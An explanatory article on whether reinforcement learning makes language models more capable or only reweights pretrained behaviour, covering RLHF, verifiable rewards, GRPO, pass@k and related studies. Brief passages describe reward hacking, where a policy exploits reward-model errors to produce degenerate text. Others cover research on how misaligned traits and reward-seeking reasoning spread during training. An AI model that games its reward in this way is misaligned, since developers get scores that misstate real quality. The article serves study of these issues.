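# Claims that reinforcement learning on language models was weak, and how they fared after reasoning models

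## How language models are trained with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have used RL in their products since 2022 as a late stage of training, after the model has learned to write from a vast body of text. Researchers have long disputed how much this stage contributes, and in 2023 and 2024 many thought it did little. Some held that it could only make behaviour the model had already learned more or less frequent. Others blamed the rewards of the time, which imitated human preferences, and expected far more from RL once models trained on real tasks with true measures of success. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, a type of model that writes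 out long chains of working before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

Whether the earlier claims survived depends a good deal on what exactly they claimed, and pinning that down takes some mechanics.

### Before any reinforcement learning

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate a response, it samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The model therefore defines a probability $\pi(y|x)$ for every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. RL researchers call this distribution the policy.

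Pretraining sets the model's initial probabilities. An optimiser goes through an enormous corpus and adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, but it is not necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may answer it or continue with more questions, as if writing an exam paper.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same training objective but applies it to a small set of good responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. Their OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for later assistants. Fine-tuning on responses from a stronger model instead of from people is called distillation. In both cases the model imitates answers it was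 given, whereas in RL it has to produce the answers itself.

### Human preferences as the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as developers practised it from 2022 to 2024, begins with comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training loss is

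$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gap between two scores thus stands for the log-odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. It is a prediction of a judgement, and the judges themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The reward model then takes the labellers' place. The language model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends there. Training looks for the policy that maximises

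$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward over the prompts in the dataset $D$. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which the RL stage started (here the fine-tuned one, not the base model). The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the new policy. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that were rare under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a policy optimised too hard against a reward model ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The objective also has an exact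 solution, which the strongest statements of the reweighting view rely on.

### A checker in place of the reward model

For some tasks, a program can test the answer, so there is no need to predict a human judgement. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how to train an open model after pretraining, named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the objective above, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts were school word problems, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a script can verify. The RLHF Book's chapter *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling* mentions that the method was almost called RL with "ground truth" rewards. That name would have suited mathematics but not programming, where a solution can pass every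 unit test without matching any reference answer.

The training loop samples several answers to each of several questions, checks them, and adjusts the model towards the correct ones. It then repeats these steps over the same data.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this loop at scale. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a base model without supervised fine-tuning. Each step used 32 questions and 16 responses to each, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. Fixed rules rewarded correct final answers and reasoning placed between the right tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found that they could be exploited in long runs.

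DeepSeek used a KL coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) but only 0.001 for R1-Zero, and it replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. This kind of penalty limits how fast the model changes but hardly limits how far it eventually moves from its starting point. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty entirely, on the grounds that a model can diverge greatly from its starting point during long reasoning training and doesn't need the restriction. Several other groups did the same. Arguments based on the KL-penalised objective therefore apply quite literally to the RLHF of 2022 but only loosely to many reasoning models.

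The order of stages also changed. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a set of lecture slides by a Tulu 3 researcher, dates the three-stage recipe (fine-tuning, reward model, RL) to 2022 and 2023. It dates the addition of RLVR to 2024 and large-scale RL as the centrepiece to 2025.

### What a single training step does

RLHF and RLVR differ in where the reward comes from. The machinery that turns a reward into a changed model is much the same in both, and it belongs to a family known as policy-gradient methods. Leaving the KL term aside, the update follows the direction

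$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $A$, the advantage, measures how much better a response did than expected. In words: let the model write a response, compare its reward with a baseline, and nudge the parameters so that the response becomes more probable if it beat the baseline and less probable if it fell short. The expectation runs over responses that the model itself wrote. A brilliant solution that the model never samples contributes nothing to the sum.

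Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in most RLHF work, gets its baseline from an additional network that predicts the reward. It also clips the updates. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, usually 20%, since the responses were sampled, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. *DAPO* points out that this is lopsided. A token with probability 0.01 gets no further push beyond 0.012, whereas for a token at 0.9 the limit would be 1.08, which is no limit at all. Likely choices can become near-certain quickly and unlikely ones rise slowly. (The remedy in DAPO was to loosen the upper bound to 28%.)

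Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and R1 used, does without the additional network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A correct response is reinforced more strongly when few others in its group are correct. In a group of 16 responses with rewards of 1 or 0, a single correct response has an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the fifteen incorrect ones has an advantage of about −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one has −1.

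If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The same happens when all 16 succeed. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail 85% of the time ($0.99^{16}$), and all the attempts in a group of 64 will fail a little more than half the time. The problem extends beyond GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small, including under PPO. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 for a problem solved half the time, about 0.1 for one solved 1% of the time, and zero for one the model never solves.

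Developers mostly avoid such prompts. *DAPO* samples more prompts than it needs and discards those whose responses are all correct or all wrong. According to the RLHF Book, many teams filter beforehand, keeping only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. This filtering saves computing time, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it steers training towards problems of middling difficulty and may limit the model's progress on problems at the edge of its ability. It proposes varying the number of samples per prompt instead. Researchers were still working on the problem in August 2026, when *Learning from Hard Prompts* proposed increasing the advantage of the few correct responses that hard prompts yield.

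A model can still learn to solve a prompt that it always fails at first. It uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on easier problems can raise its success rate on a hard one above zero, and the hard prompt then starts to contribute to training, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

### Counting solved problems

Settling it requires a measure of what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it does on a typical try. The usual one is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. For one problem with success probability $p$,

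$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. The set of problems solved at least once is the model's coverage at that $k$.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and plugging an estimate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew $n \ge k$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

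$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct out of 200 and $k=100$, this estimator gives 75% and the naive formula gives 63%. The success rate can be much higher with many attempts than with one. One of the paper's models solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, and a further-tuned version solved 37.7% at the first attempt and 77.5% within a hundred attempts.

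RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and a base model solves each 1% of the time. After RL, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 1% | 90% |
| Success rate on B | 1% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 1% | 45% |
| pass@256 | about 92% | 50% |

On one attempt, the trained model is 45 times as likely to succeed. But with 256 attempts, the base model has about a 92% chance of solving each problem ($1-0.99^{256}\approx 0.92$), while the trained model never solves B. The base model's average success rate overtakes the trained model's at 69 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains a diagram of this pattern, with two problems of the same names.

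pass@k needs careful handling at large $k$. Answers to AIME, an American school mathematics competition that serves as a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing gets any given one right within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues deal with this by reading a sample of the reasoning by hand and by including programming tasks, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. They also concede that with an astronomically large $k$ even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof. And the score depends on temperature, the setting that controls how varied the samples are: for one model Chen and colleagues found 0.2 best for pass@1 and 0.8 best for pass@100. A comparison at a single temperature can favour one of the two models.

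### What "weak" can mean

The claim that RL on language models is weak may refer to how far training moves the model, how much it improves performance, or whether it lets the model do something it could not do before. Each of these questions needs separate evidence, and their answers differ in the two-problem example.

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model, although one can also look at how many parameters changed and by how much. Raising the success rate on prompt A from 1% to 90% requires a divergence of at least 3.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) on that prompt. The divergence is this small only if the relative frequencies among the model's right answers, and among its wrong ones, stay the same. Over a response of a thousand tokens, 3.8 nats averages less than 0.004 nats per token. Because such a small movement can produce a very large improvement,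 a small measured distance is poor evidence that training achieved little.

Added performance is the rise in pass@1, here from 1% to 45%. This is what matters to most users, since they ask once and want a good answer.

New ability is the hardest to define. Measured by pass@256, the trained model in the example gained no problems and lost B. But if the base model had solved A once in a million attempts instead of once in a hundred, A would have counted as newly solved, even though the base model could in principle already solve it. The formula has no natural threshold between rare success and inability, so any claim that RL did or did not create an ability depends on the choice of $k$.

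## The view that reinforcement learning only reweights pretrained behaviour

There was a mathematical argument that RL could only make existing behaviour more or less frequent. The KL-penalised objective of RLHF has an exact solution, which is the starting model with its probabilities rescaled according to the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, even concluded that RL is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

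Korbak and colleagues first consider training without the penalty. The only aim is then a high expected reward, so the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, or divides its probability among several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. Even perfect exploration and a flawless reward would not prevent it, because the objective does not reward variety. Earlier experiments had found symptoms, such as repetitive text, in tasks from translation to code generation.

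### The exact solution

To see what the penalty does, fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Written as sums over all possible responses, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums merge into one:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

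This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and training with this objective amounts to moving the model towards it.

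Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive, and $\beta=1$, then $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the starting model's responses given that they are inoffensive. The mathematics is older than language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories of an agent, traces it to earlier work on control as inference, and notes that the proof also justifies variational inference, a standard method for approximating distributions.

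The formula also implies that RL preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses that earn the same reward. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a very small $\beta$, $\pi^*$ is nearly the distribution produced by sampling from the starting model and discarding every response that fails the check. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as another way to approximate the same sort of target. On this account, RL mainly saves sampling and checking. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs a hundred attempts on average and a checker to pick out the right one, whereas an ideally trained version needs one attempt and no checker.

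In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues built a popular training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on the same formula. They solved it for the reward,

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z,$$

and put the result into the loss that developers use to train reward models. That loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z$ cancels. What remains involves only the language model and its starting point. Developers can therefore train on human comparisons directly, without a separate reward model and without sampling responses during training. In DPO, the reward of a response is, up to a constant, $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become. Reward and reweighting are the same quantity.

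### How much reweighting the formula allows

Suppose a checker returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The probability of each correct response relative to the incorrect ones then rises by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and so do the odds of success. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

| Success rate before training | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.04 |
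|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.7 in a billion | about 1 in 45,000 | 98.6% |
| exactly 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses DeepSeekMath's coefficient, though DeepSeekMath used a different reward. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so Tulu 3's reward of 10 for a correct answer has the same effect as a reward of 1 with $\beta$ a tenth as large.

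At $\beta=0.1$, a problem that the starting model solves once in 22,000 attempts ends up with a 50% success rate. Problems it solves much more often than that become near-certain, and those it solves much less often remain mostly unsolved because the penalty for making them reliable would exceed the gain in reward. For example, raising the success rate on a one-in-a-million problem to 90% takes a divergence of at least 12 nats, which incurs a penalty of about 1.2, while the expected reward rises by only 0.9.

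So reweighting can be large, and the formula sets no limit on what RL can produce. For any policy $q$ that gives every response some probability, setting the reward to $\beta\log\big(q(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ makes $q$ the optimal policy. This works because a language model gives every token, and therefore every response, some probability. Pretraining is reweighting in this sense too, even if it starts from a network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens and would write a particular 1,000-token proof about once in $10^{4700}$ attempts. The claim that RL merely reweights therefore has content only if it comes with a bound on the amount.

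The KL penalty could provide the bound, but often doesn't. At R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001, with a reward of 0 or 1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a rewarded response by about $10^{434}$, and each change of reference model allowed the next stretch of training to multiply them again. Even for RLHF, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. It cites evidence that, at a given distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but doesn't give people more of what they actually want.

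Sampling is the tighter limit, because training can approach the optimum only through responses that the model writes. Suppose a run visits a question 100 times and samples 16 responses each time. If the model's success rate stays at one in a million, the chance of sampling even one correct answer is 0.16%. Correct answers might be common at the optimum, but training will almost certainly never find one unless progress on other questions raises the success rate first.

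The same distinction matters for coverage. At the optimum, the odds of success go up on every problem the model could solve at all, so the loss of problem B in the earlier two-problem example could not happen. When a trained model loses problems that it used to solve occasionally, the cause must be the approximation, through either too few samples or updates for one prompt that damage another. Korbak and colleagues allow for this by separating the choice of a target distribution from its approximation, and they note that the model may be unable to match the target with any setting of its parameters. A measured loss of coverage, which Yue and colleagues later looked for, is therefore evidence about how RL works in practice and doesn't follow from the theorem.

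Korbak and colleagues offer two observations in support of the bolder thesis that the success of RLHF has little to do with RL. RL without a penalty on divergence leads to degenerate text, and methods that minimise divergence from a target without being equivalent to RL get results comparable to those of RLHF. The first observation is weaker support now that DAPO has trained a competent reasoning model without the penalty. When a checker assigns the reward, many correct responses tie for the highest score, so the objective does not force the model to settle on a single one. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in their Bayesian account. For example, it does not explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments had grown roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

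### Tuning as a change of style

If the theorem leaves the amount of reweighting open, the case that it is small has to come from experiments. One of the best known, in the 2023 LIMA paper, used no RL. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. From these results the researchers drew the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people.

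In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, also from 2023, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models token by token. They let a tuned model write a response, then checked how the base model, given the same prompt and the response so far, ranked each token the tuned model had chosen. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, that token was the base model's first choice at about 78% of positions and among its top three at about 92%. Much of the remainder was stylistic, such as connecting phrases and safety disclaimers. The paper also introduced URIAL, a prompt consisting of a system message and three fixed examples. With it, some base models performed about as well as their tuned counterparts in the paper's test of assistants, without any change to their parameters.

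The two results are hard to reconcile with the idea that RLHF taught chatbots most of what they could do, but they are weaker evidence about how much tuning can change a model. In the token comparison, the base model always continues text that the tuned model has written, so it never has to produce a whole response on its own. If the two models disagree strongly at 8% of positions, a 1,000-token response contains 80 places where the base model might well have chosen a different token, and in a long calculation one of those choices could change the answer. The same question came up later in studies of reasoning models.

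The choice of test also matters. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on increasing numbers of examples and scored them on standard benchmarks for skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. A handful of examples was enough to teach the style, but accuracy on mathematics and reasoning kept rising with more examples, following a power law in every model family they tested. They concluded that judging responses only by which one people prefer can mislead when the question has a right answer, and that post-training can teach models new information to reason with. The scaling result is good evidence against the idea that a thousand examples are enough to bring out all of a model's ability. It is harder to tell whether the extra examples created new ability or brought out more of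 an existing one, because either could raise a benchmark score.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of alignment directly. They defined superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling tokens, without changing how it captures the causal relationships between them. They extracted this knowledge from tuned models as a shallow modification of the final step, token selection, and compared models that had only this modification with fully tuned ones. The modification accounted for a significant part of the effect of tuning, especially in safety and avoiding toxic language, but tasks requiring reasoning and an understanding of context needed more. They could also use the superficial knowledge extracted from a small model to align a larger one.

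Judging by these replies, the superficial alignment hypothesis describes training for style and safety fairly well but describes reasoning poorly. However, neither reply involved training a model by RL against a checker. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned on written examples, and the aligned models in the other study had mostly learned from human preferences.

### Mathematics with learned and true rewards

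DeepSeekMath, published in February 2024, reported evidence for this view from training closer to that of the later reasoning models. DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on mathematics and trained it further with GRPO. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The company then compared the model before and after RL, sampling many answers per problem. RL improved the accuracy of majority voting, which takes the most common of several sampled answers, but did not improve pass@k.

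RL can correct a model's majority vote while barely changing pass@k. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With enough samples, it will almost always solve the problem at least once, but the vote goes to the wrong answer. If RL raises the right answer to 45% and lowers the wrong one to 30%, the vote becomes correct, but pass@k barely changes because it was already near 100%. DeepSeek interpreted its result as RL promoting correct answers that were already among the model's likely ones, with no gain in underlying ability.

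There was an obvious way out for anyone who expected more from RL. DeepSeekMath's reward came from a learned reward model, so perhaps the reward was the weak point. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, tested RL without that weakness a month later. By default they gave a reward of 1 when the final answer was correct, on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of word problems. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. (The paper mostly describes these as pretrained, although one sentence calls them instruction-tuned.)

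The study compared PPO with expert iteration, which is about the simplest way for a model to learn from its own successes. The model writes 96 solutions to each training question. The researchers discard the wrong ones and the duplicates, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and repeat the procedure with the improved model until performance stops rising. Expert iteration uses no critic network. The researchers ran each method from two starting points: a model fine-tuned on worked solutions for four epochs (passes through the data), and a model without this fine-tuning that saw two examples in its prompt. The results on GSM8K were as follows.

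| Training | One attempt, 7B | One attempt, 13B | Within 96 attempts, 7B | Within 96 attempts, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| …then expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| …then PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| Two examples in the prompt | 5% | 3% | 22% | 27% |
| …then expert iteration | 31% | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| …then PPO | 32% | 41% | 50% | 83% |

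Expert iteration beat PPO from the fine-tuned start, while PPO led by a point from the prompted start. On SVAMP, which had no fine-tuned start, expert iteration won easily on single attempts (for the larger model, 69% against 51%). Havrilla and colleagues found this odd, because PPO usually needs far fewer samples than expert iteration when a network learns a task from scratch. In these experiments, both methods levelled off after about 60,000 responses. More detailed feedback did not help much. A learned model of correctness improved PPO slightly from the fine-tuned start, and rewards for matching the intermediate steps of a reference solution made no difference at best.

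They concluded that the models were hardly exploring. A better algorithm or a richer reward should make a difference if a policy finds new kinds of solution during training. But if the policy mostly samples variations on what it learned in pretraining, every method will collect much the same correct solutions and produce similar results.

The evidence on coverage is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. After four epochs of fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 72% of problems within 96 attempts, and expert iteration raised this to 80%. But Havrilla and colleagues showed that the four-epoch model was overtrained. A model fine-tuned for two epochs had lower accuracy on single attempts (36%) but higher coverage (76%). It also found more distinct correct solutions to the training questions, 3.7 on average against 2.9. Much of RL's apparent gain in coverage therefore came from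 recovering variety lost in the extra fine-tuning. PPO applied to the two-epoch model also reached 80%, and Havrilla and colleagues treated the remaining gain of about four points as insignificant.

When RL started from the prompted model, however, the 13-billion-parameter model's coverage within 96 attempts rose from 27% to 83%. Fine-tuning on a modest number of human-written solutions achieved almost exactly the same coverage, though the RL model never saw those solutions. RL therefore tripled coverage relative to its starting point but added almost nothing relative to the fine-tuned model. Part of the gain may also reflect the model learning how to present an answer, since a single attempt succeeded only 3% of the time at first.

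A defender of reweighting can explain even the tripling, because a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of going unsolved in 96 attempts. This defence is sound, but it gives up the practical claim. If RL can make answers that almost never appear come up regularly, users have little reason to care that the pretrained model already gave those answers some probability.

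These results come from two small models on school arithmetic, so they are weak evidence for a general claim about RL. The KL penalty was probably not what held the models back. Its coefficient in the PPO runs was 0.05, which with a reward of 1 would in principle let the odds of a correct response rise by a factor of almost 500 million. Sampling was a much tighter limit. PPO drew four responses per question, and if the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all four will fail in 96% of cases. The temperature also had to be low when training began from the prompted model, since higher settings often made it collapse. R1-Zero, for comparison, generated nearly 90 times as many responses as these runs needed to level off. None of this refutes the finding for the setting that Havrilla and colleagues studied, where performance had stopped improving and a longer run of the same kind would presumably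 have added little.

### Selection among rare behaviours

More recent work also treats RL as selection, but doesn't assume that selection must be weak. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes RL in terms of cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside a language model leads it to behave in a certain way. In Redwood's behavioural selection model, which deliberately resembles a prior and an update, how common a pattern becomes depends on how likely it was beforehand and how much the behaviour it causes helps it get selected.

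Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) formalises this kind of reasoning in a framework called trait selection decomposition. Apollo, which studies deception and other misaligned behaviour in AI systems, developed it with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and the researchers report that they verified it empirically across several training pipelines and models. They want to make models safer by identifying which pressure makes a misaligned trait spread and removing that pressure.

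A framework that describes how fast traits spread is compatible with very large changes, because selection compounds. A trait whose odds double at each stage of training goes from one in a million to an even chance in 20 stages. *Physics of RL* makes a related point with a mathematical toy model of reward-seeking, meaning explicit reasoning by an AI about how to get a high reward. In the model, such reasoning can still dominate after training when its initial probability is lower, provided that the training tasks are more diverse. The diversity required is roughly a power law in the initial probability. Although this is only a toy model, it illustrates why a behaviour that starts out rare is not necessarily safe to ignore.

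If training only multiplied the frequencies of existing traits, a trait with a frequency of zero would stay at zero. In a real network, training on one set of tasks also changes behaviour on others, and a combination of familiar steps may appear in response to a prompt that never elicited it before. Whether that counts as a new trait or a very rare old one depends on how finely one divides up behaviour.

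### Three claims to test

The mathematics cannot decide how strong RL is, but the experiments behind the reweighting view make claims that later ones could contradict.

One claim is that tuning changes a model's style much more than its abilities. The LIMA paper made this a general claim about what models learn in pretraining and what alignment adds, not limited to the methods of 2023. Its evidence was narrower and came from supervised fine-tuning, judged by which responses people preferred. The token comparison by Lin and colleagues covered existing chat models. Extending the claim to RL on checkable problems would require showing that trained models gain little on tasks where style cannot raise the score, and the replies from 2024 and 2025 already made that doubtful for reasoning.

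The second claim is that RL makes correct answers more frequent without widening coverage. DeepSeek reported this as a finding about its own training run. It suggested that the run had fallen short because it used only questions from the fine-tuning stage and a simple way of sampling responses, and it planned to try new questions and better search. Havrilla and colleagues likewise limited their statement to their best models and a fixed number of attempts. Neither group claimed that RL could never widen coverage. A fair test has to specify both the starting model and $k$, because the same runs in the Havrilla study can support or contradict the claim depending on those choices.

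The final claim is the prediction that limited exploration will hold RL back even when the reward is true. Havrilla and colleagues came closest to stating this in general terms. They argued that pretraining makes exploration possible, because the space of possible texts is far too large to search blindly, but also confines the search to familiar ground. However, they directed their criticism at current methods and called for techniques that explore more richly. They saw a beginning in prompting strategies that search through a tree of partial solutions and in combinations of language models with evolutionary algorithms. Their diagnosis of the 2024 experiments could still be right even if the prediction failed because ordinary sampling with a larger model, harder problems and a much longer run turned out to be enough.

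## The view that large gains need true rewards and environments

Other researchers agreed that RLHF was weak but attributed the weakness to its reward. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company earlier that year, argued this in his post *RLHF is just barely RL* in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. The post compares RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go.

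### Karpathy's argument

AlphaGo learned to win by playing games, and winning was exactly what its developers wanted. Karpathy imagines training it with RLHF instead. People would compare pairs of board positions and choose the one they preferred. A reward model would learn from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and the program would learn to play moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly. He gives two reasons why this would not have produced interesting results.

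The first reason is that the reward model would only be a "vibe check". It predicts which positions people like, and a position can look good to people and still lose. The second reason, which he considers much worse, is that training would exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model is a large network trained on a limited set of positions, so its scores for very different ones can be badly wrong. Some bad positions will get very high scores by chance, and a program trained to maximise the score will learn to reach them.

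Karpathy thinks the same happens with language models. After too much training, a model may answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to give this a high score. Developers can add such examples to the reward model's training data, but the next run will produce other bad answers that score highly, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules determine who won, which can't be gamed in this way.

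The trouble is what the scoring network learned from, not the use of a network itself. AlphaGo also used a network to estimate who was winning, but that network had learned from the results of actual games.

Karpathy also writes that nobody had convincingly demonstrated production-grade "actual" RL on a language model in an open domain at scale. He attributes this to the lack of a clear equivalent of winning a game when the task is to write a summary, tell a joke, answer a vague question about a failed software installation, or translate Java code into Python. He considers scoring such tasks objectively to be difficult but not impossible, and predicts that whoever solves the problem will have a language model with a real chance of beating people at open-domain problem solving.

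The Java example differs somewhat from the others because a developer can run the same tests on the original program and its translation. These tests reveal little about readability, but they are much closer to a true reward than human ratings are. The post leaves open the important question of how many tasks can be checked this way.

Karpathy also concedes that RLHF is useful, mainly because judging is easier than writing. For example, few people can write a good poem about paperclips, but most can pick the best of several. RLHF can therefore in principle improve a model up to the limit of what people can judge, whereas supervised fine-tuning can only imitate what they write. He adds that RLHF may also train a model to avoid inventing facts, if the reward model is good enough to detect them.

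### Earlier versions of the argument

*Intro to LLMs*, a November slide deck by Karpathy (2023), already contained the main idea. AlphaGo first imitated expert players and then improved by playing for wins. Language models had completed the first stage, and he named the lack of a reward criterion as the main challenge for the second. He expected that language models could improve themselves in domains that offer a reward function.

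John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who helped develop PPO, had raised related concerns in a talk on truthfulness in spring 2023. According to the news site The Decoder, he said RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". Labellers also made mistakes, partly because they sometimes lacked the information to check a statement. In the abstract of another talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), he described RLHF as a chain of approximations to the true objective, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

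Schulman nevertheless thought that models needed RL, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained why in an essay that April. The people who write answers for fine-tuning don't know which facts the model has already learned. Imitating their answers teaches the model to use the facts it has learned, but also to answer confidently when it lacks the relevant facts, and so to make things up. RL avoids this because the model generates its own answers, and its guesses mostly score badly.

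Goldberg suggested a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for wrong answers. With rewards of 1, 0 and −3, for example, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. This threshold depends on the sizes of the rewards, so it matters that, as Schulman also complained, OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no effective signal of how much better.

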